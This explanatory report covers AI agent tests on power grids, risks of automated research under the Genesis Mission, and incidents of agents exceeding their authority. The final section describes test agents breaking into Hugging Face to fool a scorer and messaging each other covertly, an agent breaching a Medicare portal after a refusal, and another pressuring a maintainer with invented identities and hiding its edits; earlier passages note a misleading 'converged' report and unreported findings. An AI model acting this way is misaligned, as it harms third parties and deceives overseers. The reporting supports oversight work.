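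| PowerAgentBench-SS: find the 20 worst double outages | One 39-bus grid in eight operating states | GPT-5.5, Qwen3.5, Mistral-Nemo, Command-R | Correctly reported 30%, 8%, 1% and 2% of them |
| PowerAgentBench-Dyn: repair a faulty plant model | One solar plant | Claude Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | 10, 10 and 9 successes in 10 runs |
| PowerAgentBench-Dyn: rank dangerous short circuits | Ten short circuits on one grid | Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 100%, 100%, 90%, 90%, 70% and 0% of 10 runs |

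Developers have released stronger models since the two PowerAgentBench studies of June 2026. The 2025 scores, for models such as GPT-4.1, are a poor guide to the models an agency could buy today.

### Running a calculation

The agents do best when the task is clear and software does the hard calculations. In GridMind's main task, the agent had to set each power station's output to meet demand at the lowest cost within the grid's limits. Jin and colleagues found that small, cheap models did as well as large ones, which makes sense if the solver software does most of the calculation.

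Repairing the solar plant took more judgement. In PowerAgentBench-Dyn, Zhang and colleagues gave the agents a computer model of a plant whose control settings were so aggressive that it failed all eight quality tests. An agent could change four settings and had five attempts. Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 typically succeeded at the first attempt by cutting all four settings to roughly a tenth. Haiku 4.5 tended to reach a solution in smaller steps. In its one failure, it kept adjusting the same settings without stopping an oscillation that appeared when the surrounding grid was weak.

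A sample session published by Jin and colleagues shows that numbers from trusted software can still mislead. The agent reported that it had solved the 118-bus grid with "good" convergence. Total demand was 4,242 MW, but the power stations in the solution produced only 3,868 MW, about 9% too little. On a real grid, supply and demand must match almost exactly at every moment.

The agent's reply did list the gap as a notable issue, offer possible explanations and recommend checking the figures. The gap may have been only a reporting error. But Jin and colleagues describe an automatic check that should catch solutions in which power doesn't balance, so either the check failed in this session or it tested some other quantity. An engineer in a hurry might stop reading at "Converged: Yes" and miss the warning further down.

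### Finding the dangerous outage

Deciding which failures to prepare for is harder, because the agent has to choose what to calculate. The N − 1 rule doesn't cover the loss of two components at once, which is rarer and can be much worse. A large grid with 5,000 lines has about 12.5 million pairs of lines, which is too many to study.

Mylonas and colleagues built a small version of this problem with 46 lines and transformers, which make 1,035 pairs. An agent could simulate 80 pairs and then had to report the 20 worst. GPT-5.5 did best among the language models, correctly reporting six of the 20 on average, although its score varied widely between the eight operating states. A simple rule that simulates pairs in order of how much power they carry in normal operation did better, finding 52% of the worst cases, or about ten of the 20. The agents had that ranking among their tools, so GPT-5.5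 could have beaten its own average just by following it.

The worst pair GPT-5.5 found was on average 96% as severe as the true worst pair, but a high score on this measure is easy to get, since choosing 80 pairs at random gave 93%. The simple rule found the worst pair in all eight operating states.

The other models failed in different ways. Qwen3.5 reproduced the results of one of the weaker ranking tools it was given and did about as well as random choice. Mistral-Nemo stopped after simulating 28 pairs on average. Command-R found 13% of the worst pairs but submitted a report in only one of its eight runs, so in the other seven an operator would not have learned of any dangers it found.

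Jin and colleagues also tried an easier version of the task, asking six models for the five most critical lines on the 118-bus grid. Five models gave the same list and a worst overload of 137%. GPT-5 Mini listed one different line and reported 165%. Jin and colleagues had no reference answer, and suggest that GPT-5 Mini may have taken another approach or found stress that the others missed. An ordinary script could have settled the question by simulating the loss of each line and transformer, since this grid has only 186 of them. Conventional software keeps the agent from making up an overload figure, but the language model still chooses which cases to run and which results to pass on.

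The agents were much more reliable when PowerAgentBench-Dyn gave them ten short circuits and a seven-step procedure. They had to estimate each one's severity from records of similar past cases, simulate the three that looked worst and test some remedies. When the weaker models failed, it was mainly because they couldn't operate the simulation software, not because they misjudged the danger.

For one of the three worst faults, the lowest voltage on the grid would have been 66% of normal. Before simulating, the five models that completed the task estimated between 68% and 72%, so all of them underestimated how severe the fault was. They used the same records of past cases, which may explain why they erred in the same direction. If so, this is a small example of common-cause failure, and asking a second model would not have helped.

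A newer test, *PowerBench* (2026), fits this pattern. Several frontier models did reasonably well on questions about a single device but struggled when the analysis covered several. In many of the failures, the agent had retrieved the evidence it needed but reasoned badly from it, so better access to data would not fix them.

### Acting on the result

Grid-Agent goes furthest towards control. Its language model plans a set of actions, such as moving switches, connecting batteries or cutting off some customers. Conventional software then tries the plan on a copy of the simulated grid. If the plan makes matters worse, the software undoes it and the model tries again. The hardest scenario had 29 faults at once. The fastest model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, cleared the faults in under six seconds on average, while the largest models took more than 16 seconds.

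GPT-4.1 nano, which solved only 44% of the scenarios, almost never cut off customers, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that this explains some of its failures. The instructions ranked disconnection last, after switching and batteries, which is normally the right order. But in 2003, disconnecting customers around Cleveland in time might have prevented the whole blackout. An agent that avoids drastic action can therefore be dangerous too, and a buyer who checks only for reckless commands would miss this danger.

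Zhang and colleagues claim better results than traditional methods, but they leave a direct comparison with conventional optimisation software to future work. They describe Grid-Agent as an exploration rather than a finished product. Its trial runs protect the grid only if the copy they run on matches the real grid. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) shows that a safety check can approve an agent's mistake when both rely on the same false data.

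In PowerAgentBench-SS, language models found dangerous cases, but none tried to reduce the danger, although the tools allowed it. A short conventional script that changed the power stations' output cut the average severity of the 20 worst cases by about 8%, so the models missed only a modest improvement in this test.

The remedies in PowerAgentBench-Dyn show why simulation tools are still valuable. Agents could place up to two synchronous condensers, rotating machines that help to steady the voltage. For the worst short circuit, a single machine at one location reduced the severity score from 1, the maximum, to 0.084, but adding a second at a badly chosen location raised it to 0.932. Someone reasoning in words alone would probably assume that two machines are better than one. The agents that completed the task got this right because they had to simulate each combination.

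None of the four studies publishes a count of unsafe actions, the figure a buyer would most want. Mylonas and colleagues define a "false-safe" rate, the share of dangerous cases that an agent fails to report with evidence, but their results tables don't include it. In the solar plant test, the surrounding software blocked changes to all but four permitted settings, so the agents' success there is weak evidence that they would have kept to those four without the block.

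### From a simulated grid to a live one

Engineers already do planning studies in simulators, including the two commercial programs that PowerAgentBench-Dyn uses. The tests therefore resemble the real work fairly closely for an agent that helps with such studies and leaves the decisions to engineers. They are much less informative about an agent that operates equipment.

The tests are simpler than running a real grid. The largest test grid had 300 buses, while Zhang and colleagues expect that transmission networks with thousands of buses would overwhelm a single planning agent like theirs. PowerAgentBench-SS leaves out voltage limits, so an agent could get a perfect score and still be unable to detect the kind of event that blacked out Spain and Portugal in 2025. Mylonas and colleagues vary the state of the grid, but Xia observes that they never corrupt the data the agent sees. Faulty sensors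 and outdated records are normal in a real control room.

Even the quickest models took nearly six minutes to rank the short circuits. That is fast enough for planning an evening's operation, but too slow for responding to a collapse like the Iberian grid's, which took under 90 seconds.

The number of runs in PowerAgentBench-Dyn is also small. An agent that fails one time in four would still have about a 6% chance of succeeding in all ten runs (0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.056), so a perfect score doesn't rule out a failure rate that no control room would accept. Because the ten runs repeat a single case, they are even weaker evidence of how the agent would handle a different one.

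The scores in both PowerAgentBench studies come from simple agents and shouldn't be treated as a ceiling, since a utility could add checks, retries or a vote among several runs. Failures in a simulation should probably still count for more than successes. If an agent misses half of the worst outages on a small grid with perfect data, there is little reason to expect it to find them on a large grid with poor data. An agent that finds them all would still have to handle the faulty sensors, unusual weather and time pressure of a live system.

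The tests also leave out the operators. PowerAgentBench-SS has a mode in which a person approves selected actions, but the published runs don't use it, and PowerAgentBench-Dyn leaves human approval to future versions. Al-Refai and colleagues found that inadequate human oversight was a recurring gap in all four engineering fields they surveyed, including power systems. Half of the failure paths in a control room involve operators who dismiss alarms, trust a confidently worded answer or no longer remember the manual procedure. An agency could learn about these failures only by watching its own operators work with the system, including when the system is wrong.

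## What could go wrong when AI runs research at a national laboratory?

Engineers know how a power grid should behave, so they can often spot odd advice from an AI system that helps run it. An AI system's research proposals are harder to check because research involves trying things that nobody has tried. A strange proposal may be a mistake or a valuable new idea, and sometimes the only way to find out is to run the experiment.

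### The Genesis Mission

On 24 November 2025 President Trump signed the order that created the Genesis Mission, comparing its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's. The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), requires the Secretary of Energy to build a single platform that joins supercomputers, scientific data, AI models for particular sciences, design tools, AI agents, and equipment for autonomous experiments and manufacturing. The agents are meant to explore possible designs, evaluate experimental results and automate workflows.

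The Secretary had 240 days to review which federal laboratories could let AI direct their robots and what technical and operational standards this would require. He had 270 days, only a month more, to seek a first demonstration of the platform on at least one scientific problem, although the demonstration did not have to involve robots.

The order requires the Secretary to protect classified information, meet federal cybersecurity standards and vet the people who use the platform. It has no comparable requirement for the safety of the experiments, which is left to whatever laboratory safety rules already apply. The Secretary must also report to the President every year on the platform's status, scientific results, training and partnerships, but the report doesn't have to include accidents or results that turned out to be wrong.

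The programme has grown quickly. The Department of Energy published 26 scientific challenges for it in February 2026, and the list grew to 33 in July. FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026) reports that the expansion involves 20 federal agencies with a combined commitment of more than $5 billion, while the Department of Energy says "over 15" agencies contributed to the new list. Some of the challenges are parts of earlier ones, while others are new, including using AI agents to design weapon components. The Department of Defense expects to commit over $200 million in fiscal 2026 and more than $1.3 billion in fiscal 2027.

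After the mission's first year, Darío Gil, the under secretary who directs it, reported more than 5,000 proposals, 297 projects and $2.5 billion in computing and technology from partners, according to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*. The mission aims to double, within a decade, the productivity of the $1 trillion that he says the country spends on research each year. The first-year figures measure interest and support, not discoveries, so they can't show whether the mission is on course for that goal.

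In FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, Gil also says that preparing data for AI still needs a "huge amount of effort" and that the upgrade of scientific instruments is not complete. IFP, a think tank that broadly supports the mission, had earlier urged the department to choose fewer than 26 priorities, pointing out that the Manhattan Project had one goal.

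### Why faster research puts pressure on human review

In December 2025, Gil told a House committee that AI models could work 100, 1,000 or even 10,000 times faster than traditional systems (Clare Zhang, *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*, 2025). Speeding up one step that much speeds up the whole project far less.

Suppose simulations take 50% of a project's time, experiments take 40%, and human review of the results takes 10%. If AI makes the simulations 1,000 times faster, the project becomes about twice as fast. If robots then make the experiments 1,000 times faster too, the project becomes almost ten times as fast, and 99% of the remaining time is human review. The only way to go much faster is to shorten the review.

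A laboratory that automates everything except review will therefore feel pressure to give the AI more authority, even if nobody planned to. The numbers are invented, but the pressure would exist wherever review takes a noticeable share of the time.

### An automated laboratory for microbes

Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, in Washington State, has a robotic platform called AMP2 for studying microbes that grow without oxygen. Industry uses such microbes to make fuels, chemicals and materials. IFP reports that the laboratory built AMP2 with Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company. AMP2 is one of the resources for the Orchestrated Platform for Autonomous Laboratories (OPAL), through which four national laboratories plan to share automation, robots and data analysis.

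In Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *PNNL Powers Biotechnology, Grid Operations, Nuclear Science Through Genesis AI for Science*, Chris Oehmen, a technical lead for the project, gives the example of a researcher who wants a microbe to grow faster. A run might follow the same cycle as the search for a battery liquid. The scientist chooses the microbe and sets the goal and the permitted nutrients and temperatures. The software then picks each batch of growing conditions, and robots test them in an oxygen-free chamber. Here the software draws on instruments at several laboratories, which record different things, such as the molecules in a sample or the activity of genes. It therefore also has to translate between these measurements before it can predict how well the microbe will grow.

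The scientist's choice of goal matters a great deal. Suppose the microbe doubles every 60 minutes under conditions A, but every 180 minutes if the temperature is one degree off. Under conditions B, it doubles every 75 minutes, or every 80 if the temperature is one degree off. Software that looks only for the fastest growth will choose A. But in a factory tank that runs one degree off for 12 hours, one cell would become 16 under A and 512 under B.

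Oehmen makes the same point when he says he would ask for growth that is both fast and stable. The software can help find conditions that produce both, but a person has to know that stability matters and ask for it. People also decide which organisms enter the building, how far the software may search, and whether a result is good enough to use.

It is less clear who decides to start each experiment. Oehmen describes a system that would "tell us which experiments to do next", which sounds advisory. But according to Zhang, the Department of Energy announced AMP2 as "autonomous-capable", which suggests that the same equipment could choose and run experiments without a person approving each one. An outsider can't tell from either description what the platform is allowed to do on its own.

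Another project at Pacific Northwest has a more explicit closed loop. Its AI agents will operate electron microscopes that examine nuclear materials, using what they have already seen to choose what to image next, with "little-to-no human intervention". The laboratory processed fewer than ten samples of one important uranium alloy in three years, and its target is ten every three months, more than 12 times the earlier rate. These agents would have more authority than an advisory version of AMP2, but their direct hazard is small if they can only move a microscope and take pictures.

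### What automated laboratories have achieved

Automated laboratories have done best when the goal is a single number that an instrument can measure quickly. In 2025, researchers at Argonne National Laboratory reported that their robotic laboratory, Polybot, had searched combinations of seven processing settings to make a plastic film that conducts electricity well. People chose the material, the settings and the properties to improve, and the software then chose the experiments.

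In February 2026, OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks reported a larger test, in which GPT-5 designed experiments for Ginkgo's robots to find a cheaper way to make a protein without living cells. The model tried more than 36,000 mixtures in six rounds and cut the cost by 40% compared with the best earlier result. However, the companies were reporting on their own products and had shown the saving for only one protein.

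Each round contained about 6,000 mixtures on average, so a scientist who spent one minute on each would need 100 hours to check a round. In practice, people can approve only the rules for choosing mixtures, plus perhaps a small sample. A laboratory could therefore accurately say that a person approves every round even if nobody has looked at most of the experiments.

*National Initiative for Science, National Security, and Innovation*, a set of slides from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, recommends giving AI agents little autonomy at first and increasing it only as evidence of their reliability accumulates. For agents that operate physical equipment, the slides recommend controls including a fixed protocol, independent monitoring and a way to stop the agent. These recommendations are not binding, and the slides also advise applicants for Genesis Mission funding that autonomous experiments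 and AI control of laboratory apparatus would strengthen a proposal. An ambitious team may pay more attention to the advice about funding than to the recommended controls.

### Ordinary research and the dangerous exceptions

Most automated research could not directly cause societal-scale harm. If Polybot makes a defective polymer film, someone throws it away. A battery laboratory that mixes the wrong ingredients could cause a fire or toxic leak that injures staff and perhaps neighbours, but firefighters can contain it. The exceptions are research involving weapons, products that can spread, and results or software that many other places use.

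| Research | Example from the Genesis Mission | Worst plausible harm outside the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday materials | Materials for storing energy | A local fire or leak; a hidden flaw in a widely used material |
| Industrial microbes | AMP2 | An escape, probably harmless |
| Toxic chemicals and dangerous pathogens | Screening chemicals for health effects; characterising biological threats | Mass poisoning or an epidemic |
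| Nuclear weapons | Designing components; purifying plutonium | A defect throughout the arsenal; help for another country's weapons programme |
| Models of reactors and grids | AI support for grid operators | The same error at many plants or control rooms |
| AI for science | "Self-improving" models | Faults or dangerous abilities that pass to other systems |

A laboratory can also move from one row of the table to another without buying anything. The robots that test an industrial microbe this year could test a dangerous one next year if the building were suitable and the rules allowed it. A review that covers only the software would miss this change.

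### Hazardous biological and chemical products

An automated laboratory could make something dangerous by accident. Software that searches for one property does not screen for harmful ones unless someone programs it to measure them. If a poisonous chemical scored best on the target property, the software would rank it first.

Someone could also use the laboratory to cause harm on purpose. Making a biological or chemical weapon has always required skill as well as knowledge, and robots can supply some of that skill. Even research meant to protect people can produce dangerous information. One Genesis challenge involves autonomous laboratories that test large numbers of common chemicals to find out which cause disease. The results should help regulators, but they could also help an attacker choose a chemical.

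The best evidence on whether AI helps people do hazardous biology comes from a randomised trial in the summer of 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026). The 153 participants, who had little laboratory experience, attempted a series of tasks that resembled steps in virus research. Half could use language models and the internet, and the rest could use only the internet. Among those with language models, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without, which is not a meaningful difference.

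The group with language models did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. So the models may have hindered people slightly or more than doubled their chances. Since only four or five people in each group completed the whole sequence, the trial would probably have missed even a doubling of the completion rate.

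The trial is reassuring about novices who used mid-2025 models, but newer models are considerably more capable, and nobody has published a similar trial with them. The trial also provides very little evidence about national laboratories. The novices had to do delicate work by hand, which a chatbot couldn't do for them. At a national laboratory, robots do much of the handling, and expert staff can recognise bad advice and use good advice.

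Many laboratories probably don't pose this risk, because their robots can use only what people give them. If a laboratory stocks only sugar, salts and a harmless microbe, making a dangerous pathogen would be very hard even with brilliant software. Limiting supplies offers less protection in chemistry, because ordinary ingredients can sometimes react to form something toxic, though the quantities in such experiments are usually small. The risk is therefore concentrated in the few laboratories that already hold dangerous agents or could easily obtain them.

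The Genesis Mission also includes defensive work. The Department of Energy and its partners want AI to detect unfamiliar pathogens, speed up the design of countermeasures, and catch suspicious orders for synthetic genes. These projects might well prevent more harm than the automated laboratories cause, but nobody has the data to make that comparison.

### Weapons design

The challenge on weapon components comes closest, of all those in the July 2026 list, to giving AI agents a dangerous job. The Department of Energy and the Department of Defense plan to use agents to help design conventional and nuclear weapons, including both components and full systems. The agents would turn requirements into simulations, plan tests and choose which results the experts should see. Engineers and physicists would "monitor and steer" the process. The aim is to cut development from years to months.

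In a related challenge on materials, an AI-run workflow would invent and test new ways to purify plutonium and give scientists "only the best options" to review, reducing months of work to days. Under a third challenge, on experiments and production, weapon professionals remain responsible for the most consequential technical judgements.

These arrangements give people quite different amounts of control. An engineer who steers a design can see the alternatives along the way, but a scientist who receives only the best options can't see what the software rejected or notice that it left out an entire family of safer methods. Similarly, if agents choose which test results an expert sees, the expert may never learn of an unfamiliar sign of trouble.

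A design flaw could affect a whole arsenal. In the beta-factor model, β is the share of a component's failures that have a cause common to all copies. For a flaw in a common design, β is effectively 1, because every copy has it. The armed forces might have to withdraw an entire type of weapon, or might rely on it for years without knowing that it doesn't work.

Serious harm could also follow if the AI works as intended. The Department of Energy justifies the speed-up by pointing to adversaries who want to accelerate their own weapons development. Those adversaries could justify their own speed-up by pointing to the United States. Supporters would reply that a more responsive arsenal deters war, and that falling behind would be more dangerous. Testing the AI can't settle this disagreement, because it is about nuclear strategy.

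Design errors are less worrying than they may sound, because a program that designs a component has no authority to launch anything. Specialists would still compare designs with physical tests and with simulations that laboratories have checked over decades, and the Department promises to preserve its validation standards. However, the challenge on materials also aims to "significantly reduce the need for extensive qualification testing", in part by having AI detect problems during production. Tests are one of the main ways to catch an AI system's mistakes, so doing fewer of them would remove some of this protection.

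Almost all the public evidence on this use consists of plans. In one related precedent, the Department of Energy reports that scientists have used an agent called URSA to design fuel capsules for fusion experiments, and that the Genesis platform now includes a version of it. How well such agents perform in weapons research will mostly remain secret, so the public will have to rely on reviewers inside the government.

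### Wrong results that reach reactors, materials or grids

A laboratory can harm people outside it by publishing a wrong result. Automated laboratories are prone to false positives because they test so many candidates and keep the best, some of which may have scored well by chance.

Suppose a laboratory tests 1,000 samples of alloy that are all equally strong, and its measurements have a typical random error of 5%. The highest reading will on average be about 16% too high, compared with about 8% if it had tested only ten samples. A faster laboratory, which can test more samples, therefore overstates its best result by more, even if its instruments are just as accurate. Measuring the top sample again usually exposes the error and takes little work compared with the original search.

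Repeating a measurement doesn't help if the software misinterprets the data. In 2023, a team at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported that its robotic A-Lab had made 41 new compounds in 17 days. *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman et al., 2024) re-examined the data and concluded that none of the compounds was new. It argued that the analysis had misidentified most of the materials and that the rest were already known. The A-Lab team defended its work. The dispute caused no physical harm, and outside chemists could check the claim because the team had published its data, which a weapons laboratory or a private reactor company might not do.

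Some Genesis projects would send their results directly to critical infrastructure. Pacific Northwest is one of nine national laboratories working on an AI platform for grid operators, who sometimes have as little as three hours to make important decisions. The laboratories will train the model on control data, stress tests and records of past grid failures, and operators will then test it. If it works, many operators may adopt it. They would then all be exposed to the same errors, including any caused by gaps in the training data that all nine laboratories overlooked.

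The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges* proposes using AI to help people design, license, manufacture, build and operate nuclear reactors, with the aim of at least halving the time needed and cutting operating costs by more than half. If the same model influences a reactor's design and helps prepare its safety analysis, a single misunderstanding could appear in both, and comparing them would not reveal it.

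The length of that chain is also the best reason to be sceptical about this kind of harm. Further experiments, engineering reviews, a regulator and a long period of testing stand between a laboratory result and a working reactor. There is no well-known case of a wrong result from an automated laboratory causing an accident in a reactor or on a grid. But those checks have run at a human pace, and several Genesis challenges aim to speed them up or partly automate them. The number of independent checks that remain will probably matter more than how often the laboratory is wrong.

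### Automation of AI research

Laboratories can also use AI to improve AI. In December 2025 the Department of Energy awarded Argonne $30 million for a group of laboratories that aims to build "self-improving" models for science and engineering. Congress had already provided $150 million for work towards such models.

The phrase can mean two different things. In the ordinary sense, a model improves by learning from each new batch of experiments, much as a weather model improves with more measurements. In the other sense, a system that designs better AI systems could improve its own successors, which might be even better at designing AI. Zhang reports that the $150 million is mainly for cleaning and preparing scientific data, which fits the ordinary sense.

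AI that designs AI could leave people too little time to check it. If testers need six months to examine a model and a new version arrives every three months, two newer versions will have arrived by the time testing ends. A fault in one version could also pass to the next, for example if the older model selects the training data for the newer one. Harm from a system that became much more capable than its overseers realised would fit Critch and Russell's category of harm that is bigger than the creators expected.

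*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) provides some early evidence on how close AI is to running research. The researchers gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors assessed the results and rejected both. A run on one of the papers with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had much the same outcome.

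The agents could do a lot of research work but didn't produce results that experts would accept. Two papers are far too few to estimate a success rate, and the questions came from AI research, so the findings may not apply to chemistry or physics. An agent that does all the engineering can still speed up research considerably if a person supplies the judgement, which is roughly how the Genesis Mission describes many of its projects.

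National laboratories are also unlikely to be where this risk first becomes serious. Private companies have invested over $100 billion in new data centres, according to IFP, while the awards of December 2025 totalled $320 million across all their AI projects. However, the Genesis Mission connects the laboratories to private companies. Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Energy Official Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific Discovery* (2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and the chip makers Nvidia and AMD among the mission's partners. According to IFP, partners contribute computing power and expertise and receive access to the department's data, expertise and infrastructure. The government could therefore speed up AI development at those companies without running the most advanced systems itself.

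### Theft or corruption of a shared platform

All the dangers above become harder to contain when many laboratories use the same software. The Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission Platform* describes the platform as a single coordinated system that joins computers, experimental facilities and data. GovCIO Media's *More Agencies Join Genesis Mission to Further AI-Enabled Research* (2026) reports that the first round of funding gave 342 organisations, including universities and private companies, access to the platform's shared cloud.

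Suppose each of those organisations has a 1% chance each year that an intruder takes over one of its accounts. If the chances are independent, there is a 97% chance that an intruder will take over at least one account in a given year. The operators should therefore assume that intruders will sometimes get in, and strictly limit what each account can reach, so that someone with a stolen university password can't get to plutonium research.

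A model trained on sensitive experiments may contain some of their findings, which an intruder could take by copying the model file. A single model could draw on decades of results from many laboratories, so stealing it could reveal far more than stealing one scientist's notebook. The theft would also be hard to reverse, because changing passwords wouldn't remove the intruder's copy.

Corruption may be harder to notice. An intruder who altered a shared dataset or model could make it favour slightly worse alloys or miss one type of chemical hazard, and each result would still look plausible. Scientists usually guard against error by having another laboratory repeat the work, but if both laboratories use the same corrupted model to interpret their measurements, they will reach the same wrong answer. To catch the error, at least one laboratory would have to analyse the raw data with separate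 software.

The mission's leaders take the threat seriously. Gil said in FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year* that teams had used AI to attack and defend the platform "from day one", and had improved it after each exercise. The slides from Lawrence Livermore also list a funding topic on protecting AI models, the history of datasets, and the chain of decisions in autonomous laboratories. Neither source shows how well the defences work.

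A shared platform may be safer than separate ones. If 342 organisations each built their own, many would have weak security and few would have a skilled team watching for intruders. Classified work also has its own access rules, which should keep most users away from the most dangerous information. But a failure or break-in on a shared platform could affect many laboratories at once, whereas separate systems would keep running if one failed. Whether centralisation is worth that risk depends largely on how firmly the operators separate the platform's parts, and on whether each laboratory can still do its work and check its results with the platform switched off.

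## Do AI agents stay within the authority they are given?

An AI agent can complete its task by doing something its operator never authorised. Suppose a grid operator tells an agent to clear an overload alarm using six particular switches, but no combination of the six works. The agent finds that its account can also edit the database of line limits, so it raises the line's limit from 100 MW to 120 MW and the alarm stops. The line is still overheating, and the control room has lost its warning. This differs from a prediction error, such as forecasting 85% loading on a line that then reaches 105%, because the agent miscalculated nothing and instead took an action outside its authority.

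Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls such conduct "genie behavior", after the genie who grants a wish in a way the wisher would never have accepted. The usual evidence of quality can miss this behavior, since the database edit would count as a success in a test that measures completed tasks. Greater skill may not help either, because a more capable agent makes fewer miscalculations but can find more ways round a restriction. The weak point is that the agent had access to the whole database when its authority covered only six switches.

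### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. In each task, an agent has to break into a program through one specified flaw and bring back a hidden code as proof. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking, to measure the models' full ability. It meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of those may be impossible.

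The agents found ways to leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages and to reach the internet. Between 10 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, using previously unknown flaws and login credentials that had been exposed online. OpenAI reports that they ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. By 19 July, agents had also gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters.

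OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the records. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. The attack's main purpose seems to have been to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked in order to fool it. The agents had already worked out the hidden codes from published material, but in their reasoning they assumed that the scorer would reject a code obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI's scorer did not check how codes were obtained, so the attack could not have improved any agent's score.

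The later investigation found that many agents described the attack in their written reasoning as outside their task, but carried on. One paused because its instructions did not cover an outside company's systems, then treated another agent's message, "GO", as authorisation. A few agents refused to take part. These findings do not support Fortune's (2026) initial report that the AI "didn't know it was hacking" and was just completing a task. However, Wijk and colleagues had to delegate much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, and could not rule out that it misled them.

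People could have stopped the agents earlier, but OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). A team at OpenAI noticed forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June an alert led staff to the test itself, and they advised there was no need to stop it. After the agents' activity caused an outage in early July, OpenAI repaired the package store and restarted the tests. It connected its agents to the break-in on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

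### A government website in Australia

A hacking test rewards an agent for finding ways in, but an incident a month earlier began with ordinary research. On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent in an internal test was looking for information on public medicine spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one government institute, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

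The direct harm appears to have been small. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* describes the non-public material as aggregate statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no sign that the agent had read patient records. But TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) notes that the agent got around a refusal. A person doing the same research would probably have stopped when refused, or asked for permission.

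OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, up to 54 days after the break-in, during a review of billions of past runs. It told the Australian government on 10 September, in an email to a mailbox for security tips from the public, and attributed the 29-day gap to checking the facts. Services Australia, which runs the portal, noticed the email a day later. Documents that the government released in November show that the news reached the Prime Minister's office nine days after the email was sent, about 13 weeks after the break-in. A taskforce is examining whether anyone broke the law, and Information Age reports that the incident strengthened the case for an AI safety law in 2027.

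### Tests by the AI Security Institute and others

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident in late July, after asking agents to attack a simulated computer network and retrieve a piece of data. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to plant harmful code in a public software project and invented identities to press the maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

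Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs, and five other models took none in a combined 44 runs. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind. The runs were therefore not independent, and it would be wrong to read nine in 43 as a 21% failure rate.

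AISI had deliberately allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking. No agent broke out of its test environment. Some prompts contained a mistake that made the task look impossible within its limits, but in other runs the agent had the instructions it needed and still exceeded the task's limits. OpenAI adds that the prompt identified the permitted networks but didn't explain how the agents could use the internet. AISI can't yet tell to what extent the agents reasoned as if the people they contacted were real.

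Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that independent testers found that GPT-6 Astra, a later OpenAI model, also went beyond its permitted scope, including with simulated supply-chain attacks, which compromise software that others will install. She contrasts this with OpenAI's description of Astra as the better-aligned model. OpenAI bases that description partly on a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks.

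Both results could be right, because they come from different tasks and because completing an attack takes skill as well as a willingness to start one. Suppose an older and a newer model each begin an attack in 30% of runs, but the older one completes 20% of its attacks and the newer one 90%. The older model would then complete an attack in 6% of runs and the newer one in 27%, so the newer one would be far more dangerous even though both were equally prone to overstep. A buyer should therefore ask how many attacks a model attempted as well as how many it completed.

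### How much carries over to a supervised deployment?

None of these tests shows how often an agent would overstep its authority in a control room. The testers had removed protections that customers normally get, and had often set very hard tasks. AISI found no clear indication of similar activity outside testing. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR, the research organisation behind the outside investigation, has documented 44 incidents of agents defying users' intentions, escaping test environments or faking results. Nobody knows how many runs passed without incident, so this count can't be turned into a rate.

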